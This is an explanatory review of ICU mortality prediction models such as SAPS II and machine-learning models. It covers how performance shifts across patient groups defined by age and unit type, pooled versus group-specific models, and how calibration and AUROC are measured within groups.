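# Mortality models across ICU patient groups: distribution shift by age and unit, and pooled versus group-specific models

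## What ICU mortality models predict and how they are built

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff watch each patient far more closely than on an ordinary ward, and machines and drugs can support the lungs, heart or kidneys until the patient recovers. Many of these patients die. Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, found that of 9,786 adult ICU stays of at least a day at a German university hospital, 15.6% ended in death in the ICU and 27.4% in death before the patient left hospital.

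An ICU mortality model is a formula or program that estimates a patient's probability of death from what staff record, usually in the first hours or first day of the stay. It matters whether the model predicts death in the ICU, death in hospital, or death within a fixed window such as the next 48 hours.

Hospitals divide intensive care by the kind of patient. Medical ICUs take people with illnesses such as pneumonia or sepsis, and surgical ICUs take people after major operations or injuries. Cardiac surgery units take patients straight from heart operations, many of them planned. Coronary care units began as heart attack wards and have since become general cardiac ICUs. Paediatric ICUs treat children, and neonatal ICUs treat newborns, many of them premature. These divisions are not strict. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* (Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues, 2005) covers 106 French ICUs,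 of which 34 were medical, 18 surgical and 54 mixed. The paediatric ICU of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia admits some patients as old as 24. A "patient group" means a set of ICU patients defined by age or type of unit; papers also call it a "domain" or "sub-population".

### What the predictions are for

Hospitals use the predictions mainly to compare units. They calculate the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) by dividing the number of deaths that occurred by the number the model predicted. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 35% of a unit's patients died in a year and the model predicted 30%, so the SMR is 0.35/0.30 = 1.17, or 17% more deaths than expected. The comparison is fair only to the extent that the model is accurate for the kinds of patients each unit takes. With SAPS II, a widely used severity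 score, Le Gall and colleagues found an SMR of 0.21 among drug overdose patients, whose share ranged from none to 40% across the French units. A unit that takes many overdose patients will therefore tend to have a low SMR regardless of the quality of its care.

Researchers use the same scores to describe how ill the patients in a trial were. *The case for an international severity of illness scoring system* (Tracy, Salluh and colleagues, 2025) argues that most scores fit one country's patients and rely on laboratory tests that poorer hospitals cannot run.

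Using predictions for triage, the decision about who gets a bed, is more disputed. Blanch, Abillama and colleagues (2016), in *Triage decisions for ICU admission*, point out that demand for ICU care often exceeds supply. Keegan and Soares (2016), in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, think predictions may help identify low-risk patients who could be cared for on a less intensive ward. Moralez and colleagues firmly oppose using scores for triage. The problem is that a probability describes a group. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted 90% risk of death, about 100 will survive, but the prediction doesn't identify which ones.

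Newer models serve as bedside warnings and recalculate the risk throughout the stay. Britsch and colleagues update theirs once a day. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in the Philadelphia unit that predicts crises such as cardiac arrest, rather than death, every 30 minutes. In a three-month trial in early 2026, with alerts hidden from staff, the system flagged 73% of 99 crises between one and 24 hours ahead, compared with 39% for the hospital's rule-based tool. Only about one alert in 25 came before a crisis.

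### How a severity score works

SAPS II, the second Simplified Acute Physiology Score, is an example of the method. Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993), in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, built it from 13,152 patients in 137 ICUs in 12 countries. They excluded patients under 18 and burn, coronary care and cardiac surgery patients, so the score does not cover these groups.

The builders of a score first choose variables that ICUs measure routinely. SAPS II has 17: twelve physiological measurements, age, the type of admission (scheduled surgery, unscheduled surgery or medical) and three serious chronic diseases. Next comes the weight of each variable, which usually comes from logistic regression. This method works with the odds of death, meaning the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and fits the equation

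ln(odds of death) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Each X is the patient's value on one variable. Each β is a weight, which the fitting procedure sets so that the predictions match the recorded deaths as closely as possible. Raising X₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of death by e^β₁. Keegan and Soares give a rule of thumb of at least ten deaths for every variable. A database with thousands of deaths easily meets this, but a small unit with 60 deaths could support only about six variables, which makes it hard to build a model for that unit alone.

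SAPS II expresses its weights as whole points. Staff take the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours and look up the points. In the table that Medical Algorithms' *New Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* reproduces, a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 199 earns nothing, 70 to 99 earns 5 points and anything below 70 earns 13. The sample patient in ClinCalc's *SAPS II Calculator* has the following abnormal findings:

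| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 70–74 | 15 |
| Urine output under 0.5 litres a day | 11 |
| On a ventilator, with poor oxygen transfer (PaO₂/FiO₂ of 100–199) | 9 |
| Medical admission | 6 |
| Blood bicarbonate under 15 mEq/L | 6 |
| Blood urea nitrogen 28–83 mg/dL | 6 |
| Reduced consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale 11–13) | 5 |
| Systolic blood pressure 70–99 mmHg | 5 |
| Heart rate 120–159 | 4 |
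| Temperature 39 °C or more | 3 |
| Total | 70 |

A second logistic formula converts the total into a probability:

logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × ln(score + 1)

probability of death = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

For a SAPS II score of 70, the logit is −7.7631 + 5.1590 + 4.2503 = 1.6462. The odds are e^1.6462, about 5.19, and the probability of death is 5.19/6.19, or 83.8%. A patient under 40 with the same measurements would not get the 15 age points, so the score would be 55 and the predicted risk about 58%. SAPS II adds the same points for age whatever else is wrong with the patient, and the same points for low blood pressure at 25 as at 75. That is a strong assumption for a model used on people of very different ages. Other general scores are built the same way with longer or shorter lists of variables, from 16 in MPM₀ III to 142 in APACHE IV.

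### What machine learning changes

Machine-learning models replace the points table with a much larger set of weights, which a training algorithm sets from patient records. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, divided each stay into hourly bins and gave neural networks 52 variables. Four were fixed (age, sex, height and weight), and the other 48, mostly laboratory tests and vital signs, changed over time. To predict death in the ICU, the networks processed the first 24 hours in order, so a falling blood pressure could count differently from one that was low throughout.

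Many hourly cells are empty because nobody runs every blood test every hour. Rockenschaub and colleagues carried the last known value forward, filled in the training patients' average where no value yet existed, and added a 0/1 marker to show which values were measured. Severity scores handle missing values more crudely, counting them as normal. The markers can help a model because doctors often order a test when they are worried about something, but they can also mislead it in a unit where doctors have different ordering habits.

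Britsch and colleagues instead used gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new small tree of yes-or-no questions corrects errors left by the trees before it. The inputs were daily summaries, such as the lowest blood pressure or the average lactate. There were 131 inputs on the first day and 248 on later days, when changes since the day before were also available.

### AUROC and calibration

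Two measures of quality recur throughout this literature. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three survived, with risks of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

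Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. The five risks above add up to 1.9, close to the two deaths that occurred. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order of the patients would not change, but the predicted number of deaths would fall below one.

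SAPS II did this in France. On 38,745 admissions that Le Gall and colleagues had set aside for testing, the original formula had an AUROC of 0.858 and an SMR of 0.841, so it predicted more deaths than occurred (the paper's abstract has the direction reversed). They then re-estimated the formula's three coefficients on other French patients, which brought the SMR to 1.009. The AUROC stayed the same because a higher score means a higher risk in both formulas. For the sample patient with 70 points, the new French coefficients give a risk of about 68% instead of 84%.

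After the re-estimation, SAPS II was accurate on average but not within every age group. The SMR was still 0.74 in patients under 40 and 1.18 in those over 79, even though the score already includes age. Le Gall and colleagues then added six variables, including further points for age, and the two ratios became 1.05 and 0.99. This is evidence that a single formula for all patients can be inaccurate for particular age groups, and that adding variables to it can correct the errors, at least among adults and for groups defined by the variables it includes.

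The newer models have higher AUROCs than the older scores. Britsch and colleagues reached 0.886 on held-out patients, against 0.773 for a daily score that combines SAPS II with a measure of treatment intensity. The comparison is a little unfair to SAPS II, which was designed to predict death in hospital from the first day of the stay, not death within 48 hours from any day.

### Four ways to get a model for one group

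A hospital with a large medical ICU and a small cardiac surgery ICU has four options for predicting mortality in the cardiac surgery unit.

- It can train a model on its cardiac surgery patients alone. This is a group-specific model.
- It can train a model on the medical patients and use it unchanged on the cardiac surgery patients. This is a transferred model, with the medical unit as the source group and the cardiac surgery unit as the target group.
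- It can train one model on the patients of both units together. This is a pooled model.
- It can start from the medical model or the pooled one and adjust it with cardiac surgery data. This is an adapted model. The adjustment may be as light as the French re-estimation of three coefficients.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, write the training data of a pooled model as a mixture, P = Σ q_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of patients in group g and q_g is that group's share. If 95% of a hospital's patients are medical, errors on cardiac surgery patients add little to the total training loss, so a pooled model may fit those patients poorly. However, a flexible model that takes unit type as an input can treat the two units differently where they differ and still learn from all patients what the units have in common.

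### The public databases

Most of the research draws on a handful of open collections of hospital records.

| Database | Origin | Size | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One Boston hospital, 2001–2012 | 61,532 ICU stays | Adults, plus 8,100 stays by newborns; no older children |
| MIMIC-IV | The same hospital, 2008–2019 | About 70,000 records | Adults |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | Over 200,000 admissions | Adults |
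| AmsterdamUMCdb | One Dutch hospital | Over 23,000 admissions | Adults |
| HiRID | One Swiss hospital | Over 32,000 stays | Adults |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Subset of MIMIC-II, the forerunner of MIMIC-III | 12,000 stays, first 48 hours only | Adults, labelled by type of unit |

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the only one of the six databases that includes newborns. None of the six covers the years between infancy and adolescence. *Systematic review and comparison of ICU datasets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2021) found four public adult ICU databases: MIMIC-IV, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID. According to *BOLD*, a blood-gas dataset assembled from several of these collections, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV may share patients from 2008 to 2012, and their patient identifiers cannot be linked. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested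 on MIMIC-IV may therefore be tested on some of the patients it was trained on.

The mix of patients also varies greatly between databases. Rockenschaub and colleagues counted 79% of eICU admissions as medical and 72% of AmsterdamUMCdb admissions as surgical; HiRID does not record the type of unit. Among stays long enough for their mortality task, 5.5% of eICU patients and 15.8% of AmsterdamUMCdb patients died in the ICU.

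### The case against pooled models

Critics of pooled models argue that a single model for all ICU patients will serve some of them badly, and that each group should have its own. The argument has four premises:

1. Patient groups differ, in their measurements, in their death rates, or in what the same measurements imply about the risk of death.
2. Transferred models lose accuracy in the target group.
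3. Pooled models lose accuracy too, although their training data include the target group.
4. Group-specific models do better than pooled ones.

None of these premises follows from the one before it. A model can transfer well between very different groups if its inputs already capture the differences. A drop in performance on transfer also doesn't show whether pooling would work. Britsch and colleagues saw their model's AUROC fall from 0.886 to 0.859 when they applied it unchanged to MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on both hospitals might have lost nothing. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested pooling across their four databases, and models trained on all of them generally matched or beat models trained on the target database alone. Their groups were hospitals and countries, not ages or types of unit, so the result counts against the last two premises only by analogy. A pooled model that does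 worse in newborns than in adults may still be the best one available for newborns, either because their deaths are harder to predict or because there are too few newborns to train a separate model.

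## Four ways in which one patient group can differ from another

A model trained on one group of patients may or may not be wrong about another, depending on which part of the data differs. Write P_g(x, y) for the joint distribution of group g. Here x stands for all the inputs that the model receives, such as age, heart rate and blood tests, and y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It factors in two ways:

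P_g(x, y) = P_g(x) · P_g(y | x)

P_g(x, y) = P_g(y) · P_g(x | y)

P_g(x) is the mix of patients in the group, and P_g(y | x) is the risk of death for each kind of patient, which a mortality model estimates. P_g(y) is the group's death rate, and P_g(x | y) is the mix of patients among those who died and among those who survived. Both equations hold for every group, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between groups.

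- Covariate shift: P_g(x) differs and P_g(y | x) does not. One unit takes older patients than another, but an 80-year-old with the same readings has the same risk of death in both.
- Prevalence shift: P_g(y) differs and P_g(x | y) does not. A bad influenza season raises a unit's death rate, but the patients who die look like those who died before, and so do the survivors. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists "label shift" and "target shift" as other names for it.
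- Concept shift: P_g(y | x) differs. Patients often arrive from a planned heart operation on a ventilator and come off it within a day. A pneumonia patient on a ventilator is in much greater danger.
- Measurement shift: the recording differs. If x* is the patient's true condition, the unit records x = m_g(x*), and m_g varies between groups. One unit reads blood pressure from a line in the artery, another from a cuff on the arm.

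The definitions overlap. A prevalence shift also changes P_g(y | x), since a patient with given readings is more likely to die in a group with higher mortality. It has its own name because it changes every patient's odds of death by the same factor, which makes it easy to correct.

| Kind of shift | AUROC in the target group | Calibration in the target group | Repair in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
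| Covariate | Rises or falls with the spread of risk | Unchanged if the model has the risk right for every x | None for a correct model; reweighting for a misspecified one |
| Prevalence | Unchanged | All risks too high, or all too low | Change the intercept |
| Concept | Usually falls | Wrong by different amounts for different patients | Refit, or add the group as an input |
| Measurement | Falls with noisier readings, rises with more precise ones | Risks too extreme, too close to the average, or all offset | Recode the inputs; refit if the noise differs |

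### Cases that fit two definitions

A difference in age between patient groups can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on whether the model has age as an input. Suppose older patients have a higher risk of death than younger patients with the same blood pressure and blood tests. If age is not an input, the same inputs correspond to different risks in the two groups, which is concept shift. If age is an input, the groups differ in their inputs instead, which is covariate shift. Newborns and adults pose a harder problem because, once age is included, no newborn has the same inputs as any adult, so there is no x at which to compare their risks.

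A heart rate of 140 is normal in a young infant but a warning sign in an adult, and SAPS II gives an adult 4 points for it. If the model's inputs don't include age, this is again concept shift. But one can also treat it as measurement shift, where what matters is how far the heart rate is from normal for the patient's age. That view suggests a different fix, which is to recode heart rate as its distance from the age norm. A single weight may then work for both groups.

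Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A coronary care unit may test nearly everyone for it, and a surgical unit only the patients whom doctors suspect of having a heart attack. This apparent measurement shift can act as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what made the doctors suspicious. If they went only by readings that the model also has, tested and untested patients with the same readings have the same risk, and the shift is covariate. If they also went by something the model lacks, such as chest pain, tested patients are at higher risk than untested patients with the same readings, which is concept shift.

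Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, studied the same problem with lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation that ICU doctors order selectively. Of 11,362 stays in the PhysioNet 2012 data, 51% had a lactate test in the first day. The tested patients were far sicker: 78% were on a ventilator, against 44% of the untested, and 18.4% died, against 10.3%. Delord fitted a logistic regression without lactate to the tested patients, and it predicted that 12.3% of the untested patients would die. Routine inputs such as age, consciousness, type of unit and basic blood tests therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gap in death rates, leaving an error of two percentage points. This modestly supports the premise that transferred models lose accuracy. It also shows that two groups can have very different inputs but only slightly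 different risks at the same inputs.

Estimating the missing lactate values from those of the tested patients did not reduce the error, which stayed at 2.0 points. Delord recommends recalibrating the model separately for tested and untested patients, because a single correction cannot remove errors that differ between the groups.

Markers for missing values, like those in Rockenschaub and colleagues' networks, solve part of the problem. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, proved that with such markers a change in how often values are missing is only a covariate shift, if values go missing at random or for reasons captured by inputs that every patient has. Without the markers, a model that treats missing values as zeros can do worse in the new setting than always guessing the average outcome. The condition on why values go missing is doubtful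 in an ICU. In Delord's data, patients on a ventilator or with an arterial blood sample were more likely to have a lactate test even after accounting for the model's inputs.

### Correcting for a different death rate

Bayes' rule splits the odds of death for a patient with inputs x into two factors:

odds(y = 1 | x) = [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] × [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)]

The left factor is the odds of death in the group as a whole. The right factor measures how much more likely these inputs are among patients who die than among survivors, and under a pure prevalence shift it is the same in both groups. To adapt a model from the source group to the target group, we therefore multiply its predicted odds by the target group's overall odds of death and divide by the source group's. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the correction in this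 form, which assumes that P(x | y) is the same in both groups.

The death rate was 18.6% in one medical unit and 4.9% in one cardiac surgery unit. The overall odds of death were therefore 0.186/0.814 = 0.2285 in the medical unit and 0.049/0.951 = 0.0515 in the cardiac surgery unit. To correct the medical model's predictions for the cardiac surgery unit, the predicted odds are multiplied by the ratio of these two numbers, 0.2255. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, which become 0.097, a risk of about 9%. A predicted 80% becomes 47%, and a predicted 5% becomes 1.2%. In a logistic regression, the whole correction is to add ln(0.2255) = −1.49 to the intercept β₀.

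The correction does not change the AUROC, and neither did the French re-estimation of SAPS II. The AUROC also stays the same when the model is applied to the new group. Van Amsterdam (2024) proved this in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, using the fact that AUROC depends only on P(x | y).

The 9% is right only if survivors in the two units look alike, and they probably do not. Many patients who will recover well from heart surgery spend their first hours unconscious on a ventilator, as many dying medical patients do. No single factor can correct for that, because the model needs to give the ventilator a smaller weight in cardiac surgery patients. A hospital can run a partial check. If the corrected risks of its cardiac surgery patients do not average 4.9%, the units differ in more than their death rates.

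Van Amsterdam argues that prevalence shift describes diagnosis better than prognosis. A heart attack causes chest pain, so a clinic that sees more heart attacks sees more chest pain of the same kind. But a death next week does not cause today's blood pressure. For models that predict the future from its causes, van Amsterdam therefore expects groups to differ by covariate shift, with calibration carrying over and AUROC changing. Published tests of heart disease models in new patients partly fit this expectation. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the 1,170 tests concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so they could not show whether calibration carries over.

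Intensive care does not fit either pattern neatly. Low blood pressure helps to cause death, but it is also a symptom of an infection that may kill by other routes. When a hidden disease drives both the inputs and the outcome, as Delord describes in ICU patients, van Amsterdam's analysis does not guarantee that either calibration or AUROC will stay stable. For mortality models, the two theorems are therefore best treated as limiting cases.

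### Why AUROC moves when the patients change

Van Amsterdam proves that under covariate shift, a model perfectly calibrated in the source group stays perfectly calibrated in the target group, as long as every kind of patient in the target group also occurs in the source group. The AUROC still changes, because it depends on how widely patients' risks are spread.

Suppose that half the patients in one unit have a 10% risk of death and the other half a 50% risk, and that a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Its AUROC is 0.74. In a second unit, half the patients have a 25% risk and half a 35% risk, and the model's predictions are again exact. The death rate is 30% in both units, but the AUROC in the second is only 0.56 because the patients' risks are closer together. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* relates the AUROC directly to the standard deviation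 of the model's score on the log-odds scale. A lower AUROC in newborns or heart surgery patients is therefore weak evidence that transferred models lose accuracy, unless calibration is also worse or a model trained on those patients does better.

### Correctly specified and misspecified models

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its weights gives the true risk for every x. For such a model, maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic regression, finds the true weights given enough patients, whatever mix of patients supplied the records. Under covariate shift, those weights are also right for the target group. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that no other method that learns from the source group alone can improve on maximum likelihood in the worst case by more than a constant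 factor.

How many source patients are enough depends on both groups. The error in their theorem is inversely proportional to the number of source patients, but it also grows as those patients provide less information about the weights that matter in the target group. A unit with few patients under 30 needs many more records before its model is accurate for them, even if the model has the correct form.

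A misspecified model, however, can fail under covariate shift. Suppose that the log-odds of death rise by 0.5 for every degree by which body temperature departs from 37 °C, in either direction, and that a developer fits a straight line to data from a medical unit. Most abnormal temperatures there are fevers, so the fitted line rises by nearly 0.5 per degree. Patients often come out of heart surgery cold. The line puts the log-odds for a patient at 35 °C about 1 below those for a patient at 37 °C, but the true log-odds are 1 above, so the predicted odds are too low by a factor of about seven. The relation between temperature and risk is the same in the medical and heart surgery units, so the only shift is covariate shift, and the error comes from fitting a straight line to a V-shaped relation.

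Reweighting can help here. The developer counts each source patient w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x) times, so if cold patients are ten times as common in the cardiac surgery unit as in the source group, each one counts as ten. The line then fits the cardiac surgery unit better and patients with fever worse. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that such weights matter only when the model is misspecified. If the model has the right form, they waste data. If the source group has no patients of a kind found in the target group, the ratio is infinite and weighting cannot help.

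The same example shows how pooled models can lose accuracy. When medical patients dominate the pool, the straight line predicts risk poorly for the cold surgical patients, and a line fitted to the cardiac surgery unit alone would be more accurate for them. But a pooled model whose slope can change at 37 °C would fit both units without losing accuracy.

It is unclear how far modern models escape the problem. Ge and colleagues consider large models flexible enough to count as nearly well specified, but they also cite a proof that unweighted fitting is not optimal under covariate shift for some flexible curve-fitting methods. One reason, suggested in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf and colleagues, 2012), is that with limited data a learning method may favour simple functions that fit well where most training patients lie and poorly elsewhere. A neural network trained on a few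 hundred cold patients among tens of thousands of others may be about as wrong for the cold patients as the straight line is.

### Noisier, sharper and offset readings

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated measurement shift by changing only the precision of the readings. They built a model with one input on 2,000 simulated patients, tested it on another 2,000, and repeated the test 10,000 times for each scenario. When the readings were noisier in testing than in training, the AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, dropped to 0.38, so high predicted risks were much too high and low ones much too low.

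More precise readings had the opposite effect. The AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the calibration slope was 3.1, so the model predicted risks too close to the average for almost every patient. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the model transferred well.

Adding a constant to every reading left the AUROC at 0.700 and made the model overestimate the odds of death by about a sixth on average. Developers can remove such an offset by recoding the input, for example by subtracting the known difference between two blood pressure devices. They cannot remove random noise this way, because the lost information cannot be restored, so they have to refit the model with weights that suit the poorer readings. Luijken and colleagues doubt that statistical corrections will often be practical, because they require patient-level data from both settings and because differences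 in measurement are hard to separate from differences in the patients. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, regard a different disease prevalence as easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models, and local habits of ordering and recording tests as much harder.

### "Because the features have different distributions"

Papers on clinical prediction often attribute a model's failure in a new patient group to a difference in the distribution of its inputs. In *An Adversarial Domain Separation Framework for Septic Shock Early Prediction*, Khoshnevisan and Chi (2020) compared records from Christiana Care in Delaware and the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. African American patients made up 22.5% of the Christiana Care population and about 2% of the Mayo population. The distribution of blood levels of bilirubin, a marker of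 liver function, also clearly differed. On average, staff recorded vital signs every 44 minutes at Mayo and every 244 minutes at Christiana Care. They argue that, because of these differences, models trained on one system's data often fail on the other's, and so do models trained on both.

These figures support the premise that groups differ, but they are not evidence for or against the other premises, because none of them measures P(y | x). Two hospitals can have very different bilirubin levels while a given level carries the same risk of septic shock in both. Khoshnevisan and Chi use "covariate shift" for any difference that comes from the patient populations, which assumes equal risks and would need to be checked. The difference in recording frequency, which is measurement shift, is more likely to cause trouble. In their experiments, training on both systems' records with a method that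 adapts to each system improved detection 48 hours ahead by more than 9% over training on each separately, which is evidence against keeping the records apart.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to test whether a model performs worse on another patient group because the inputs differ. It divides the loss of performance into parts. One part comes from a changed relation between x and y among the kinds of patient that both groups contain, and another comes from kinds of patient that were rare or absent in training. The different inputs are responsible only if the second part is large.

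Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, trained a tree-based model to predict ICU mortality on eICU patients from four Midwestern hospitals, after deliberately removing many of the older patients, and tested it on four Southern hospitals. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (lower is better), rose by 0.0366, and they attributed 29.5% of the rise to the difference in patients' ages. Adding more older Midwestern patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8%, so the model had learned too little about older patients. Covariate shift can therefore do real harm, but age explained less than a third of the loss here, even though the researchers had created the age gap themselves.

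Their method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, drawn up in advance, because the loss in performance alone does not identify the kind of shift. For example, a model can lose exactly the same amount of performance when x causes y and the distribution of x changes as when y causes x and the distribution of y changes.

### Giving the model the group label

When the same readings carry different risks in two units, adding the type of unit as an input removes the concept shift between them, because patients from different units no longer have the same inputs. The model then estimates P(y | x, g), which is the same function for everyone. A pooled model therefore need not fail because of concept shift between known groups.

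However, the model must be able to use the label. A logistic regression that includes the type of unit as a separate term can only raise or lower everyone's risk in that unit, as the prevalence correction does. To give the ventilator a smaller weight after heart surgery, it needs a product term, ventilator × cardiac surgery unit. Decision trees and neural networks can learn such combinations by themselves if there are enough deaths in each group.

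A model can sometimes infer a patient's group without being given the label. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can tell which hospital a record came from by the traces that local practice leaves in it, and can use this to improve its predictions at the hospitals in the training data.

A group label doesn't improve predictions for a group that was absent from training, because there are no records from which to set that group's weights. Lasko and colleagues describe how developers usually add a new site's data to the training set and performance recovers there, but it can be nearly random again at a third site. The same problem is harder to notice with age, because the formula accepts any number. A model trained on adults will return a risk for a patient of age zero, but that risk is only an extrapolation from the trend among adults.

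## Measuring a model's failure in one group

A mortality model returns a prediction for every patient, including those in groups where it works poorly. Finding those groups requires testing the model on each group separately. Many papers instead lead with a single AUROC for all test patients, which can be fairly high even when the model does no better than chance within every group.

### An overall AUROC mixes two kinds of comparison

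Take two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A 5% die, and in group B 20%. A model predicts 5% for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B. It can't rank anyone inside either group, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both. To get the overall AUROC, pair every patient who died with every survivor, and give a pair one point if the patient who died had the higher risk and half a point for a tie:

| Patient who died | Survivor | Pairs | Points per pair | Points |
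|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | ½ | 23,750 |
| Group B | Group B | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | ½ | 80,000 |
| Group B | Group A | 200 × 950 = 190,000 | 1 | 190,000 |
| Group A | Group B | 50 × 800 = 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 437,500 | | 293,750 |

The overall AUROC is 293,750/437,500, or 0.67. All of the gain over chance comes from pairs in which the patient who died and the patient who survived are in different groups, and these make up 53% of all pairs. An ICU model that has learned little more than which units have high mortality can reach a similar AUROC.

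Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved that the overall AUROC splits this way, into a weighted average of within-group and cross-group parts. The cross-group parts can differ even when the within-group parts agree. In their model of coronary disease risk, built on data from the Framingham heart study, the AUROC was 0.768 within each sex. But the model ranked a man who developed the disease above a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, and a woman who developed it above a man who did not only 73.7% of the time. That gap doesn't prove an error, because in the example above the cross-group figures are 1 and 0 even though every predicted risk matches its group's death rate.

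### Calibration inside a group

Four measures of calibration appear in this literature, and an analyst can calculate each of them for one group at a time.

- The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is the standardized mortality ratio under another name. Below 1, the model predicts too many deaths.
- The calibration slope is the β in the logistic regression logit P(death) = α + β × logit(predicted risk), fitted to the group's own patients. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 that they are too close to the average.
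- The calibration intercept is the α in the same equation with β fixed at 1. It is 0 for a model that is right on average and negative for one whose risks are too high.
- The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration.

Some papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, use the intercept from the regression that also fits the slope. That α is the log-odds of death among patients with a predicted risk of 50%, so it can differ from 0 in a group whose average predicted risk matches its death rate.

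Suppose now that a better model sorts the same 2,000 patients into four levels of risk:

| Predicted risk | Group A: patients | Group A: deaths | Group B: patients | Group B: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 616 | 8 (1.3%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| 20% | 272 | 16 (5.9%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| 50% | 100 | 20 (20%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| 80% | 12 | 6 (50%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

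| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| O/E | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.39 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.058 | 0.117 |

The model ranks patients about equally well in both groups, but in group A it predicts 145 deaths and 50 occur. At every level of predicted risk, the true odds of death in group A are a quarter of the predicted odds, as a pure prevalence shift would produce. Adding −1.39 to the model's intercept for group A would fully correct the miscalibration.

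The calibration slope misses the problem. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of the 40 papers they examined from 2016 and 2017 that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. The O/E ratio can also miss the problem, because it can equal 1 when risks that are too high for some patients cancel risks that are too low for others. This is roughly what happened with the re-estimated SAPS II across French age groups.

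The Brier score is also misleading because it is lower, and so apparently better, in group A, where the predicted risks are wrong. Deaths are rarer there, and rare outcomes give low Brier scores almost regardless of the model. A fairer baseline is the score from predicting each group's own death rate for all its patients, which is 0.0475 in group A and 0.16 in group B. The model does better than this baseline in group B but worse in group A. Correcting the intercept would lower its score in group A to 0.042.

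### Why the AUROCs of two groups are not comparable

A common audit compares each group with everyone else. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests each group's AUROC against that of all remaining patients, with a correction for the number of groups tested. A significant difference shows that the model ranks one set of patients better than the other. It doesn't show that a better model exists for the group with the lower AUROC, because patients with similar risks are hard to rank even when the model estimates every patient's risk correctly.

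Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used simulations to test a one-variable model. When they narrowed the variable's spread by a quarter without changing its effect on risk, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the model was still correct. When they instead widened the spread by half and weakened the variable's effect by a third, the AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the model now exaggerated the differences in risk between patients.

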